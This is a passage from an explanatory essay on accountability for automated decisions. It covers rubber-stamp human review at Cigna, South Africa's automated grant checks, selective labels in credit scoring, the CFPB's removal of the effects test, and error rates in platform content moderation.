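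Romanchuk and Bondar expect that adding more automated tests, the obvious remedy, would make the problem worse, because a list of passed tests is quicker to read than the work itself and gives the reviewer another reason not to look. After a failure, the reviewer can point to the tests, even though they may have relied on the agent's own statement that it had finished the job. The approval log doesn't help, because it contains the same entry whether the reviewer studied the change or just clicked. Similarly, an employee's name beside a step in Michigan's log didn't show whether that person had thought about the case.

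The paper presents no data and argues that it needs none because its conclusion follows from its assumptions. But one of those assumptions is that nobody is responsible for the decisions as a group, so the paper partly assumes the lack of responsibility that it concludes. Another is that reviewers' understanding collapses once their workload passes a threshold. Both conditions could be avoided if the 50 reviewers carefully read 2,100 randomly chosen decisions and a named manager answered for all 35,000.

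Romanchuk and Bondar accept something like this as a solution. An organisation can slow its agents down, make someone responsible for whole batches or for the system, or let the system act alone and accept liability for the results. They therefore conclude only that individual approval becomes meaningless past a certain volume of decisions, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests.

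### A medical review in 1.2 seconds

Software at the American health insurer Cigna compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for it, and doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to an internal spreadsheet, one doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months.

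Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 vitamin D test that his own doctor had ordered. A Cigna doctor signed a refusal to pay for it, calling the test medically unnecessary, although it had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though it is hard to see how he could have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer overruled the company.

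Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. The company did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Those figures don't show how many refusals were wrong. Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without reading them, because a proper review could cost more than the test.

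Doctors didn't review each refusal because Cigna had designed the system that way, not simply because they faced a sudden flood of work. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, said that making doctors review each refusal would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more of them. Another former executive said the legal department had approved the idea. In 2014, before Cigna added a nerve test to the list, a company presentation estimated that adding it would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. People with authority understood the policy very well, even if nobody understood van Terheyden's claim when Cigna first refused it.

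The spreadsheet also shows that Romanchuk and Bondar are too pessimistic about what records can reveal. An approval log can expose an uninformed review if it records how long the reviewer spent, since nobody can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A long recorded time is weaker evidence that a review was informed, because the reviewer may have opened the file without reading it.

### Human oversight and the moral crumple zone

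Despite such cases, governments keep prescribing human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes it as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and finds that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them. It also finds that the policies still make faulty systems look safe enough to use, and that they shift the blame for errors from agencies and vendors to the staff who operate the systems.

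The hospital doctors who corrected little of the bias in their patients' risk scores are an example of the first flaw. In Michigan, though, fraud findings held up better on review when an investigator had also handled the case. The cases investigators handled may have differed from the rest, but the investigators may also have prevented some false accusations.

Green would move the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its staff could perform the oversight it planned. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would be slow, but it would force an agency like the one with 50 reviewers to calculate in advance whether they could handle the work.

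*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame shifts to operators. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish compares this to an operator who takes the blame and so protects the automated system and its designers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made a disastrous mistake, but others had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored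 repeated trouble with the filters that clogged and set off the accident.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided the following year not to charge Uber. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, because she had been looking at her phone. But the idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, raises the question of why the company relied on one person to stay alert for hours while a machine did the driving.

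Elish's accidents show how this can happen, but not how often. The Robodebt inquiry, for example, blamed ministers and senior officials more than the people who answered the phones. But misplaced blame can allow a harm to continue, because an investigation that ends by blaming a careless operator leaves the design unchanged. Van Terheyden at first suspected that the doctor who signed his letter hadn't taken much care. He knew nothing about the system behind it, and a complaint about her alone would have left that system in place.

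### Making the organisation answer

The law can hold an organisation responsible regardless of what its staff felt or understood. Employers have long had to pay for harm their employees cause at work, and courts can treat software in a similar way. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information its website's chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

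The form of liability affects whether anyone looks for errors. If officials are liable only for harm they knew about, they have a reason not to commission a report that would document it. If the organisation must pay for every wrongful decision regardless of who knew, ignorance is no defence, but it may still profit when the people affected don't know they were wronged. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a refusal made through its system. At that rate, an insurer that pays wrongly refused $350 claims only on appeal would pay an average of $17.50 per claim, even if every appeal succeeded.

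A lawsuit over a whole system can avoid this problem, because the court doesn't have to wait for each person to complain. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with little or no income. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and software checked their details against government databases and their bank accounts. The bank check counted every deposit as income. If a woman let a neighbour who had no bank account receive R700 in wages through hers, the software would classify her as ineligible, because the income limit is R624 a month.

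She could appeal, but the rules barred her from submitting new evidence, such as a letter from the neighbour. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, according to the organisations that challenged the rules, the database checks had a wrongful exclusion rate of 33% and 99% of appeals failed. Appeals that only recheck the same data will almost all fail, whether or not the original refusals were right.

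In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court in Pretoria declared both checks and the online-only rule unconstitutional. The judge, Leonard Twala, agreed with the government that such a large scheme needed protection against fraud. But he found that the state had kept using the "fully automated" bank check to reduce the number of recipients. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, while its budget covered 10.5 million.

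The court treated the rules as the decision and the state as responsible for them, so it did not need to find an official who had understood, or failed to understand, any particular refusal. This resembles one of the options Romanchuk and Bondar set out, in which someone answers for the whole system, and it required no new theory of machines. Getting a full answer was still hard. The judge complained that the social development department and the agency that ran the checks had "totally abdicated their responsibilities" in the case by leaving the Treasury to defend them. The court ordered the government to draw up plans to raise the grant and fix late payments, but it awarded no compensation to people whom the checks had wrongly refused.

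It is also unclear how many people that was. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes the decline to the new digital process. But the April rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the software can't account for the whole fall. Gaffley argues more carefully that automated decisions aren't inherently unlawful, but that someone has to monitor whether they comply with the constitution.

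The government appealed. The Department of Social Development's *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement* says that the department disagreed with the ruling and its implications for running the grant. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*). The judges questioned whether it was fair to make people who couldn't afford a phone apply online.

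*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government had put the policy meant to replace it on hold until the judgment. An appeal ordinarily suspends a South African court's order, so 22 months after the High Court decided who was responsible, its ruling still did not oblige the agency to stop using the bank check.

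## Credit, and whether anyone can know what would have happened otherwise

The woman in the South African example could have proved her real income with a letter if the rules had let her submit one. A borrower whom a bank wrongly refuses cannot prove that they would have repaid, because the bank never made the loan. Missed payments show a bank within months or years that it approved a bad borrower, but its accounts contain no record of the mistake when it refuses a good one.

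This leaves the lender with selective labels. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and it exists only for the people the lender approved. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, proposes a way to evaluate models on such data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a judge who refuses bail never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Better record-keeping can't solve this, because the missing outcomes never happened.

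### What a 5% default rate leaves open

Suppose 10,000 people apply for the same kind of loan. The lender approves 6,000, and 300 of those, or 5%, default. If it had approved everyone and all 4,000 refused applicants had repaid, there would still have been 300 defaults, or 3%. If all 4,000 had defaulted, there would have been 4,300, or 43%. The default rate for all applicants therefore lies between 3% and 43%, and the lender's own data can't narrow the range.

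The range is 40 percentage points wide because the lender refused 40% of the applicants. It would be just as wide with a million applicants in the same proportions. An analyst could raise the lower limit to 5% by assuming that refused applicants are at least as risky as approved ones, but that takes for granted that the lender's screening works, which is in doubt.

Lenders have known about this problem for decades. They call their attempts to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved "reject inference". In a simple version, the lender builds a model from its 6,000 borrowers, uses it to guess an outcome for each of the 4,000 applicants it refused, and then builds a second model from all 10,000. But the guesses add no new information about the people it refused. If loan officers had turned away applicants who seemed evasive in interviews, without recording it, the refused applicants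 would be riskier than their files suggest. They might be safer if the officers had been prejudiced, but the calculation would be the same.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes treating experts' judgement as the outcome in cases where they would consistently agree. This is sensible if the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the model will learn it as fact. A lender can get better evidence by checking whether applicants it refused repaid loans from other lenders, although this only works for applicants whom another lender accepted.

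### Approving some people at random

The most direct remedy is to lend to some of the people the model would refuse. Suppose the lender approves 400 of the 4,000 at random, and 352 of them, or 88%, repay. The best estimate is then that 3,520 of the 4,000 would have repaid, though allowing for chance, the true number is probably between about 3,400 and 3,650. This puts the estimated default rate for all 10,000 applicants at 7.8%, give or take little more than one percentage point. Without these loans, the rate could be anywhere from 3% to 43%.

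The test shows how many good borrowers the lender was refusing, but not who they were. It also doesn't prove that refusing them was bad business. If the lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, then 100 loans to this group earn $8,800 and lose $8,400, for a profit of $400. If each default costs $800 instead, the same loans lose $800 overall. In that case the lender had a commercial reason to refuse 3,520 people who would have repaid, because it couldn't tell them apart from the 480 who wouldn't.

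At the higher cost, the lender would lose only $3,200 on the test, but 48 people would have a default on their credit records. The lender could limit the damage by offering smaller loans, although people who repay $500 might not repay $5,000. Similarly, a borrower who can manage payments at 8% interest may default at 25%. Whether someone would have repaid therefore depends on the size and interest rate of the loan.

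The 400 applicants also have to be chosen at random. If staff choose them, they will probably pick the most promising ones, and the result will provide little evidence about the rest.

### Lenient officers, matched applicants and mortgage data

Disagreement among a lender's staff sometimes provides something close to an experiment. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses such disagreement in a method called contraction. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each loan officer. The most lenient officer approves 900. A stricter one approves 700, and 49 of those borrowers default. An analyst takes the lenient officer's 900 loans, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 200 that a model ranks as riskiest. If 35 of the remaining 700 defaulted, the model would have done better than the strict officer while approving the same number of applications.

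The comparison is fair only if the two officers received similar applicants, which is why random assignment matters. It also provides no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient officer refused. Because the comparison requires officers who differ in leniency, a lender can no longer make it once it uses one model with one cutoff for every application.

In matched-pair testing, two people with equivalent finances, for example one Black and one White, approach the same lender, and researchers compare how it treats them. The method assumes that the pair differ in nothing else that matters to the lender. Because it only compares treatment, it can reveal unequal treatment without anyone knowing who would have repaid, but it can't show that a lender treats everyone equally badly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal agency that regulates consumer lending,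 published a small matched-pair pilot for business loans in 2024. Consumer groups later cited it as evidence of discrimination. The bureau replied in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) by quoting the pilot's warning against generalising from its results.

For home loans, federal law also requires most lenders to report their applications and decisions, along with applicants' race, sex and income. Researchers can use the public part of these data to compare refusal rates among similar applicants. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from lawyers on one side of a current lawsuit, cites a New York attorney general's report for the claim that applicants of colour are refused more often regardless of credit score, income and loan size. This kind of comparison assumes that researchers have accounted for everything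 that legitimately affects risk. A lender can always point to something they left out, and researchers can't settle the argument by checking whether the refused applicants repaid, because those applicants never received the loans.

### Why thin credit files matter

A refusal can be mistaken even if the lender treats every score alike, because some people's scores are less accurate. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this using the anonymised credit records of 50 million Americans, linked to data on property, mortgages and household characteristics. To test the scores of people who had been refused mortgages, they checked whether those people defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among approved borrowers, defaults on other debts were closely related to defaults on mortgages, and the method assumes that the same would have been true of those refused.

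Accuracy here means how often a score rates a borrower who later defaulted as riskier than one who didn't. A coin toss would get this right half the time. By this measure, a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. If the score ranked 80 out of 100 pairs correctly for other applicants, a 7% drop would mean about 74 for these applicants.

Blattner and Nelson also modeled how mortgage lenders decide. This required estimating how risky the applicants at the margin were, so they used the inspections that check whether banks serve their local communities. Banks approve more loans just before an inspection, so the extra borrowers are people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. If the timing of inspections is unrelated to who applies, the extra borrowers' defaults show how risky such applicants are. In this model, the random error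 in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large as in other applicants'.

A simplified calculation shows how that can turn an approval into a refusal. Suppose two applicants each have a score that implies a 4% risk of default, while people like them average 12%, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. A sensible lender combines the score with the average, giving the score more weight the more precise it is. If the first applicant's score gets 80% of the weight, the lender estimates her risk at 5.6% and approves her. The second applicant's score has an error 2.2 times as large, so it gets only about 45% of the weight. The lender estimates her risk at 8.4% and refuses her, although she may be just as safe.

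Blattner and Nelson tried to narrow the gap in accuracy by building a separate model for each group and by giving minority borrowers more weight in training. The gap barely changed, even with machine learning models that used hundreds of details from credit reports. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer past loans or shorter histories, explained about half of it. Retraining a model, which Kleinberg and colleagues recommend for tracing the cause of a disparity, can therefore show that the data are too thin, but it can't supply the missing data.

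In their simulations, making scores equally precise would reduce the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people it would have made financial sense to approve anyway. These estimates come from a market model that leaves out how lenders set interest rates, so they are better evidence that the problem is large than of its exact size.

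### How a refusal affects the next model

A person who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one. Her file stays thin, her next score is less reliable, and another lender may refuse her for that reason. Blattner and Nelson suggest calling this "credit score hysteresis," after the term economists use for unemployment that lasts because people have been out of work.

The lender's data deteriorate too. Suppose it refuses nearly everyone with casual work and accepts only a few who have large savings. When it retrains its model, those few are the only casual workers whose outcomes it knows. The new model may rate casual workers with savings as safe, but it has no data on those without. If the lender refuses them again, the next model will have the same gap.

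Routine checks may not reveal that a lender is refusing people who would have repaid. The CFPB requires lenders whose scoring systems use an applicant's age to check regularly that the scores still predict risk. It suggests, for example, calculating the rate of late payments in each band of scores, using the lender's loan portfolio. That can show that the lender is approving too many bad borrowers, but not that it is refusing good ones, because the people it refused aren't in the portfolio.

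Testing a replacement has the same weakness. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one. If a new model would approve 500 people whom the old model refused, the lender doesn't know whether they would have repaid. It can check the new model's approvals only for people the old model also approved, so the most useful improvement, approving good borrowers the old model refused, is the hardest to demonstrate.

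### What the applicant finds out

When American lenders turn down an applicant, they have to send her an adverse action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the main reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. It isn't enough to say that her score was too low.

In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance that this duty applies however complex the lender's model is, so a lender can't send a vague notice because it doesn't understand the reasons for its model's output. Further guidance in 2023 warned lenders against just ticking the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too general.

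A specific notice can expose a factual mistake. An applicant who reads that she was refused because of a bankruptcy will know whether she has ever been bankrupt. But a notice that gives "length of employment" as the reason may be accurate even if she would have repaid the loan in full. She learns what the model relied on, but has no way to show that its prediction about her was wrong. She also can't tell from the notice whether the lender refused other people like her.

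In the Apple Card controversy, applicants compared results themselves. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although the couple filed joint tax returns. Other customers, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services began investigating Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

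The department reported in March 2021 that it had found no violation of fair-lending law. It had examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that men and women with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results. Spouses who share their money can have very different credit histories, for example if only one is the main holder of their cards. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

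The complaints had been loud and easy to understand, but a comparison between two spouses couldn't establish discrimination. The department's larger comparison was much better evidence, though it concerned how the bank treated applicants with similar histories. If a woman's history was short because earlier lenders had refused her or put accounts in her husband's name, the bank could treat her the same as a man with an equally short history and still underestimate how likely she was to repay.

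### The end of the federal effects test

For decades, American fair-lending rules gave lenders a reason to look for discrimination even when nobody had intended it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. From 1977 the regulation recognised an "effects test", or disparate-impact liability. Under this test, a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking rule that hurt one group more, unless the rule served a legitimate business need that a less harmful rule couldn't meet.

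Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, illustrates this with a bank that may not refuse people for being divorced. Its model instead uses changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. Both are proxies for marital status, because neither causes default and neither helps predict it once the model includes marital status itself. If another variable predicted default equally well without tracking divorce, the effects test would have required the bank to use that instead. But a minimum income for an overdraft could pass the test even if it excluded more women, as long as income predicted repayment at that level of credit.

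In April 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test and added a sentence stating that the Act does not provide for it. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The bureau argued that the Act, unlike laws on housing and employment, has no wording about the effects of a decision. It also worried that the test led lenders to consider race and sex to avoid being sued, and discouraged them from trying new methods. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

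Opponents argued that the test was especially useful for complex AI systems. This seems right for detection, because a model has no intentions and its developers may not know that one of its several hundred variables tracks divorce. The old rule gave lenders a legal reason to find out. Under the new rule, if a lender checks its model and finds a disparity, a plaintiff may later be able to use that knowledge as evidence of intent, while a lender that never checks is fairly safe.

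Some lenders may continue testing anyway. According to the CFPB, industry groups pointed out that other federal and state laws still impose disparate-impact liability, and asked for confirmation that lenders may keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their results. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised such liability under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages but not credit cards or car loans. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* quotes a critic who notes that the bureau admitted it often lacked the data to quantify the rule's costs and benefits.

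Other federal changes have reduced outside scrutiny. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026. A separate CFPB rule on small-business lending, summarised in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, dropped loan prices and the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders will have to report. Lenders have until January 2028 to comply. Researchers will then be able to see that a lender refused a business, but not what reason it gave.

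The new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that a group of housing advocates and two firms that test lenders' models for bias sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The written arguments in that case run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts development association filed a second lawsuit in October, according to Rouzer. Under the amended rule, lenders must still send adverse action notices, so an applicant still learns why a lender refused her, although the bureau no longer treats unintended disparities as violations.

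States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Campbell alleged that its underwriting model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. Earnest also agreed to test and oversee its AI models. No court ruled on the allegations. The alleged practice illustrates the problem of missing outcomes, because it judged applicants partly on whether other people from their college had repaid.

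### Who should have to prove what

Under the effects test, the person challenging a lender usually had to find the less harmful alternative. Fagan would leave that burden with plaintiffs, if they get data for testing, because it is hard to trust a lender to carry out a costly search for evidence against itself. This only partly solves the problem of selective labels, because a plaintiff who obtains every record the lender holds will still have no outcomes for the people it refused.

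Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that developers of predictive optimization systems should have to justify why using them wouldn't be harmful, so that critics don't have to prove that it is. These systems use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and base decisions on the prediction. The paper reviews 387 reports, articles and web pages and studies eight consequential systems in detail. The same objections applied to all eight. For example, an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, the outcome in the data may differ from what the institution cares about, and the people a system is used on may differ from those in its training data.

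Selective labels strengthen their case, because only the lender can create the evidence that it refused good borrowers, by approving some of them. If critics must provide that evidence, a harmful model can remain in use indefinitely. In later work on fairness, Narayanan adds that a neutral criterion such as income may be unfair where some groups find it much harder to get well-paid jobs. Proof that a model predicts repayment well doesn't answer that objection, so it might not be enough to justify using the model.

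One reply is that human lenders don't know what would have happened to the people they refuse either, so requiring proof only from the model would leave in place loan officers who have never had to provide any. Kleinberg and colleagues also ask how a lender should judge risk without income, assets or past repayment, since nearly any information about a borrower reflects earlier inequality. They cite research on bail in New York which found that ranking defendants by predicted risk could, in principle, let courts jail 42% fewer people without increasing crime. Both that estimate and any defence of the judges require assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done if released.

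The reply is correct about the missing outcomes, but human lenders produce more evidence by accident, because they disagree about whom to approve. An institution that replaces its officers with one model loses that evidence. It seems fair to ask the institution to replace the evidence too, by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Britain's benefits department already does something similar by mixing randomly chosen claims with those its fraud model selects.

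A trial like this could also give developers a practical way to meet the burden that Wang and colleagues propose, and it could test loan officers' decisions in the same way. But the full results for a five-year loan would take five years, and by then the lender may have replaced the model several times.

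## Content moderation, and whether the people harmed can raise the alarm

Content moderation is the work of enforcing an online platform's rules about what people may post. Someone whose post is removed knows what she wrote and can read the rule she supposedly broke, so she ought to be able to recognise a mistake, whereas a rejected borrower can't know whether she would have repaid. Large platforms remove millions of items a day, and they remove a huge number by mistake. If the users they wrong complained reliably, faults in the software would show up quickly.

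### From a wrong removal to a counted error

Suppose a platform removes a million posts in a month, and 10% of the removals, or 100,000, are mistakes. It notifies 60% of the affected users, so 60,000 people could appeal. One in ten of them, or 6,000, does, and half of those appeals succeed. The platform has now recorded 3,000 errors in a million removals, an apparent error rate of 0.3%, when the real rate is 10%. Of the other 97,000 people whose posts were wrongly removed, 40,000 were never told, 54,000 were told but didn't appeal, and 3,000 appealed and lost.

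The number of successful appeals can also move in the wrong direction. If the platform starts notifying everybody, the number rises from 3,000 to 5,000 and its moderation seems to have got worse. Hiding the appeal form and halving the number of appeals would make its record look better.

On real platforms, people drop out at every step before they can raise the alarm. Michigan's unemployment agency sent notices to accounts that claimants no longer opened, and some platforms have sent no notices. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* states that over one year the company increased how often it notified users when it restricted their posts after government reports. The notification rate rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram and is now close to 100%, so some of these users were previously not notified.

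Appealing can be difficult too. In a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, a researcher describes users whose appeal button didn't work or led to a blank page. Meta told others to prove their identity and then rejected their documents. These rejections particularly affected transgender people and sex workers, whose documents often didn't match the name or gender on their accounts. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, people can appeal "unless there are extreme safety concerns", an exception that could shut out people facing the most serious accusations.

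### What happened when the moderators went home

In spring 2020, the pandemic gave outsiders a rare chance to see what human reviewers had been catching. YouTube's software normally flagged suspicious videos for people to check. With most reviewers at home, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either remove only what its remaining staff could check or let the software remove many more videos unchecked. It chose the second option, knowing that some of the removed videos would be innocent.

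YouTube removed six million videos in the first quarter of 2020, according to MyJoyOnline, and 11.4 million in the second, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The appeal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | 11.4 million |
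| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Users appealed almost the same share of removals as before, even though their appeals were now twice as likely to succeed. The number of appeals was therefore a poor guide to the software's accuracy, and the success rate was a better one.

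The 161,000 reinstated videos are probably a small share of those removed by mistake. YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos the software has flagged, and in spring 2020 it removed many such videos without anybody watching them. We can't work out from the appeals how many removals were mistakes, because people who feel sure they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. YouTube also usually withheld strikes, the penalties that can eventually lead to someone losing their channel, if no person had reviewed the video. This protected creators but gave them less reason to appeal.

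YouTube's shift from human moderators to software wasn't a clean comparison of the two, because YouTube also made the software stricter. It accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that extremism removals rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Appeals on Facebook fell that spring because the company had too few reviewers to offer them consistently. Anyone who judged the two companies by the number of complaints would have concluded that Facebook's moderation had improved.

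### Meta's estimate of its own mistakes

A platform can estimate its errors without waiting for complaints by rechecking a sample of its removals. In January 2025, while announcing looser rules on speech, Meta said that one or two in every ten of its removals might be mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate, which covers December 2024 and excludes action against large spam attacks. Meta was removing millions of items a day at the time, and at that rate every million would have included 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes.

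Meta began publishing a regular worldwide figure later that year. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers check a sample of removed items against the rules. Two people may check the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says the company estimates the number of mistakes by multiplying the error rate for each kind of violation by the number of removals of that kind, then adding up the results. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that the estimate for July to September 2025 was more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together they come to about 570,000 a day.

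These figures support the view that automation makes harm easier to find, since the sample can include posts whose authors never learned of the removal. The measure also picked up a bug that Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says more than doubled wrongful removals for "a very brief period" of unspecified length in late 2025. But the estimate depends on Meta choosing to take the sample and publish the result, and reviewers judge whether a removal was wrong by Meta's own interpretation of its rules. The estimate also helps almost none of the users whose posts were wrongly removed, because rechecking a sample identifies only the mistakes in that sample.

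### The Instagram bans of 2025

Meta's estimate counts posts and other content, so it doesn't measure how often the company wrongly bans an account. During 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that this had happened to them. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that by August more than 500 had contacted the broadcaster and over 36,000 had signed a petition. Meta had accused many of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation.

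The people in the BBC's report weren't told which posts had caused their bans. A 21-year-old woman in Texas could only guess that hers was for a photo of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. Because she didn't know which post Meta objected to, she couldn't argue that it was innocent.

A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, spent a month appealing his Instagram ban. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked his case and agreed that he had broken the rules. At the end of July Instagram restored his account and apologised for getting it wrong. It banned him again within hours of the BBC asking Meta about him. Until the apology, Ryan's ban would have counted as correct, and confirmed by a person, in any count based on appeals.

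Meta admitted in June that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied any wider problem. It often reversed individual bans when the BBC asked about them, and the woman in Texas got her account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case. None of this shows how many bans were wrong, since people can sign a petition out of sympathy and some who say they are innocent may be guilty. But in July Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta falsely accused the holders of 6,350 accounts.

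The Oversight Board issued its first ruling on a permanent ban in June 2026. The Board received more than 750 public comments (*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, Oversight Board, 2026). Many came from people who said Meta had accused them of child exploitation without cause, they couldn't appeal, or they never got an explanation. The Board has no power to hear their cases, and could rule on this ban only because Meta referred the case to it.

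The Board found the ban justified because the account had threatened a journalist. But she had also struggled to complain, and Meta reviewed the threats only after she contacted employees she knew. The Board asked platforms to give banned users detailed reasons and a fair appeal, and to publish meaningful figures on bans.

### Europe's attempt to repair the chain

The European Union's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, is meant to keep people from dropping out before a wrong decision is corrected. A platform that restricts someone's post or account must send them a statement of reasons. The statement must give the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule the platform relied on, whether it used automation, and how the user can contest the decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls these statements the most developed existing record of individual decisions with contents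 set by law.

The user can then appeal to the platform. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed against 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30%, or almost 50 million. Because users choose whether to appeal, this doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong.

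Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, free or for a small fee. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to obey the ruling. The largest published set of results comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers disputes with Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. In the year to March 2026 the centre received more than 24,000 disputes and decided about 10,300. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could look at the material. The rate was 52% for posts the platform had removed and 63% for posts it had left up.

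But the centre saw the disputed content in fewer than 3,000 cases. In the other 7,378, or 72% of its decisions, the platform didn't provide it, so the centre ruled for the user by default. The platform can ignore these rulings.

Banned users fared worst. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of their disputes but could properly review fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in about a third of those. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't locate the post that had led to the ban. Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* reports that platforms often blamed "operational limitations". The centre doesn't handle cases about child sexual abuse material, so it can't help people facing the same accusation as Ryan.

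### Harms without a complainant

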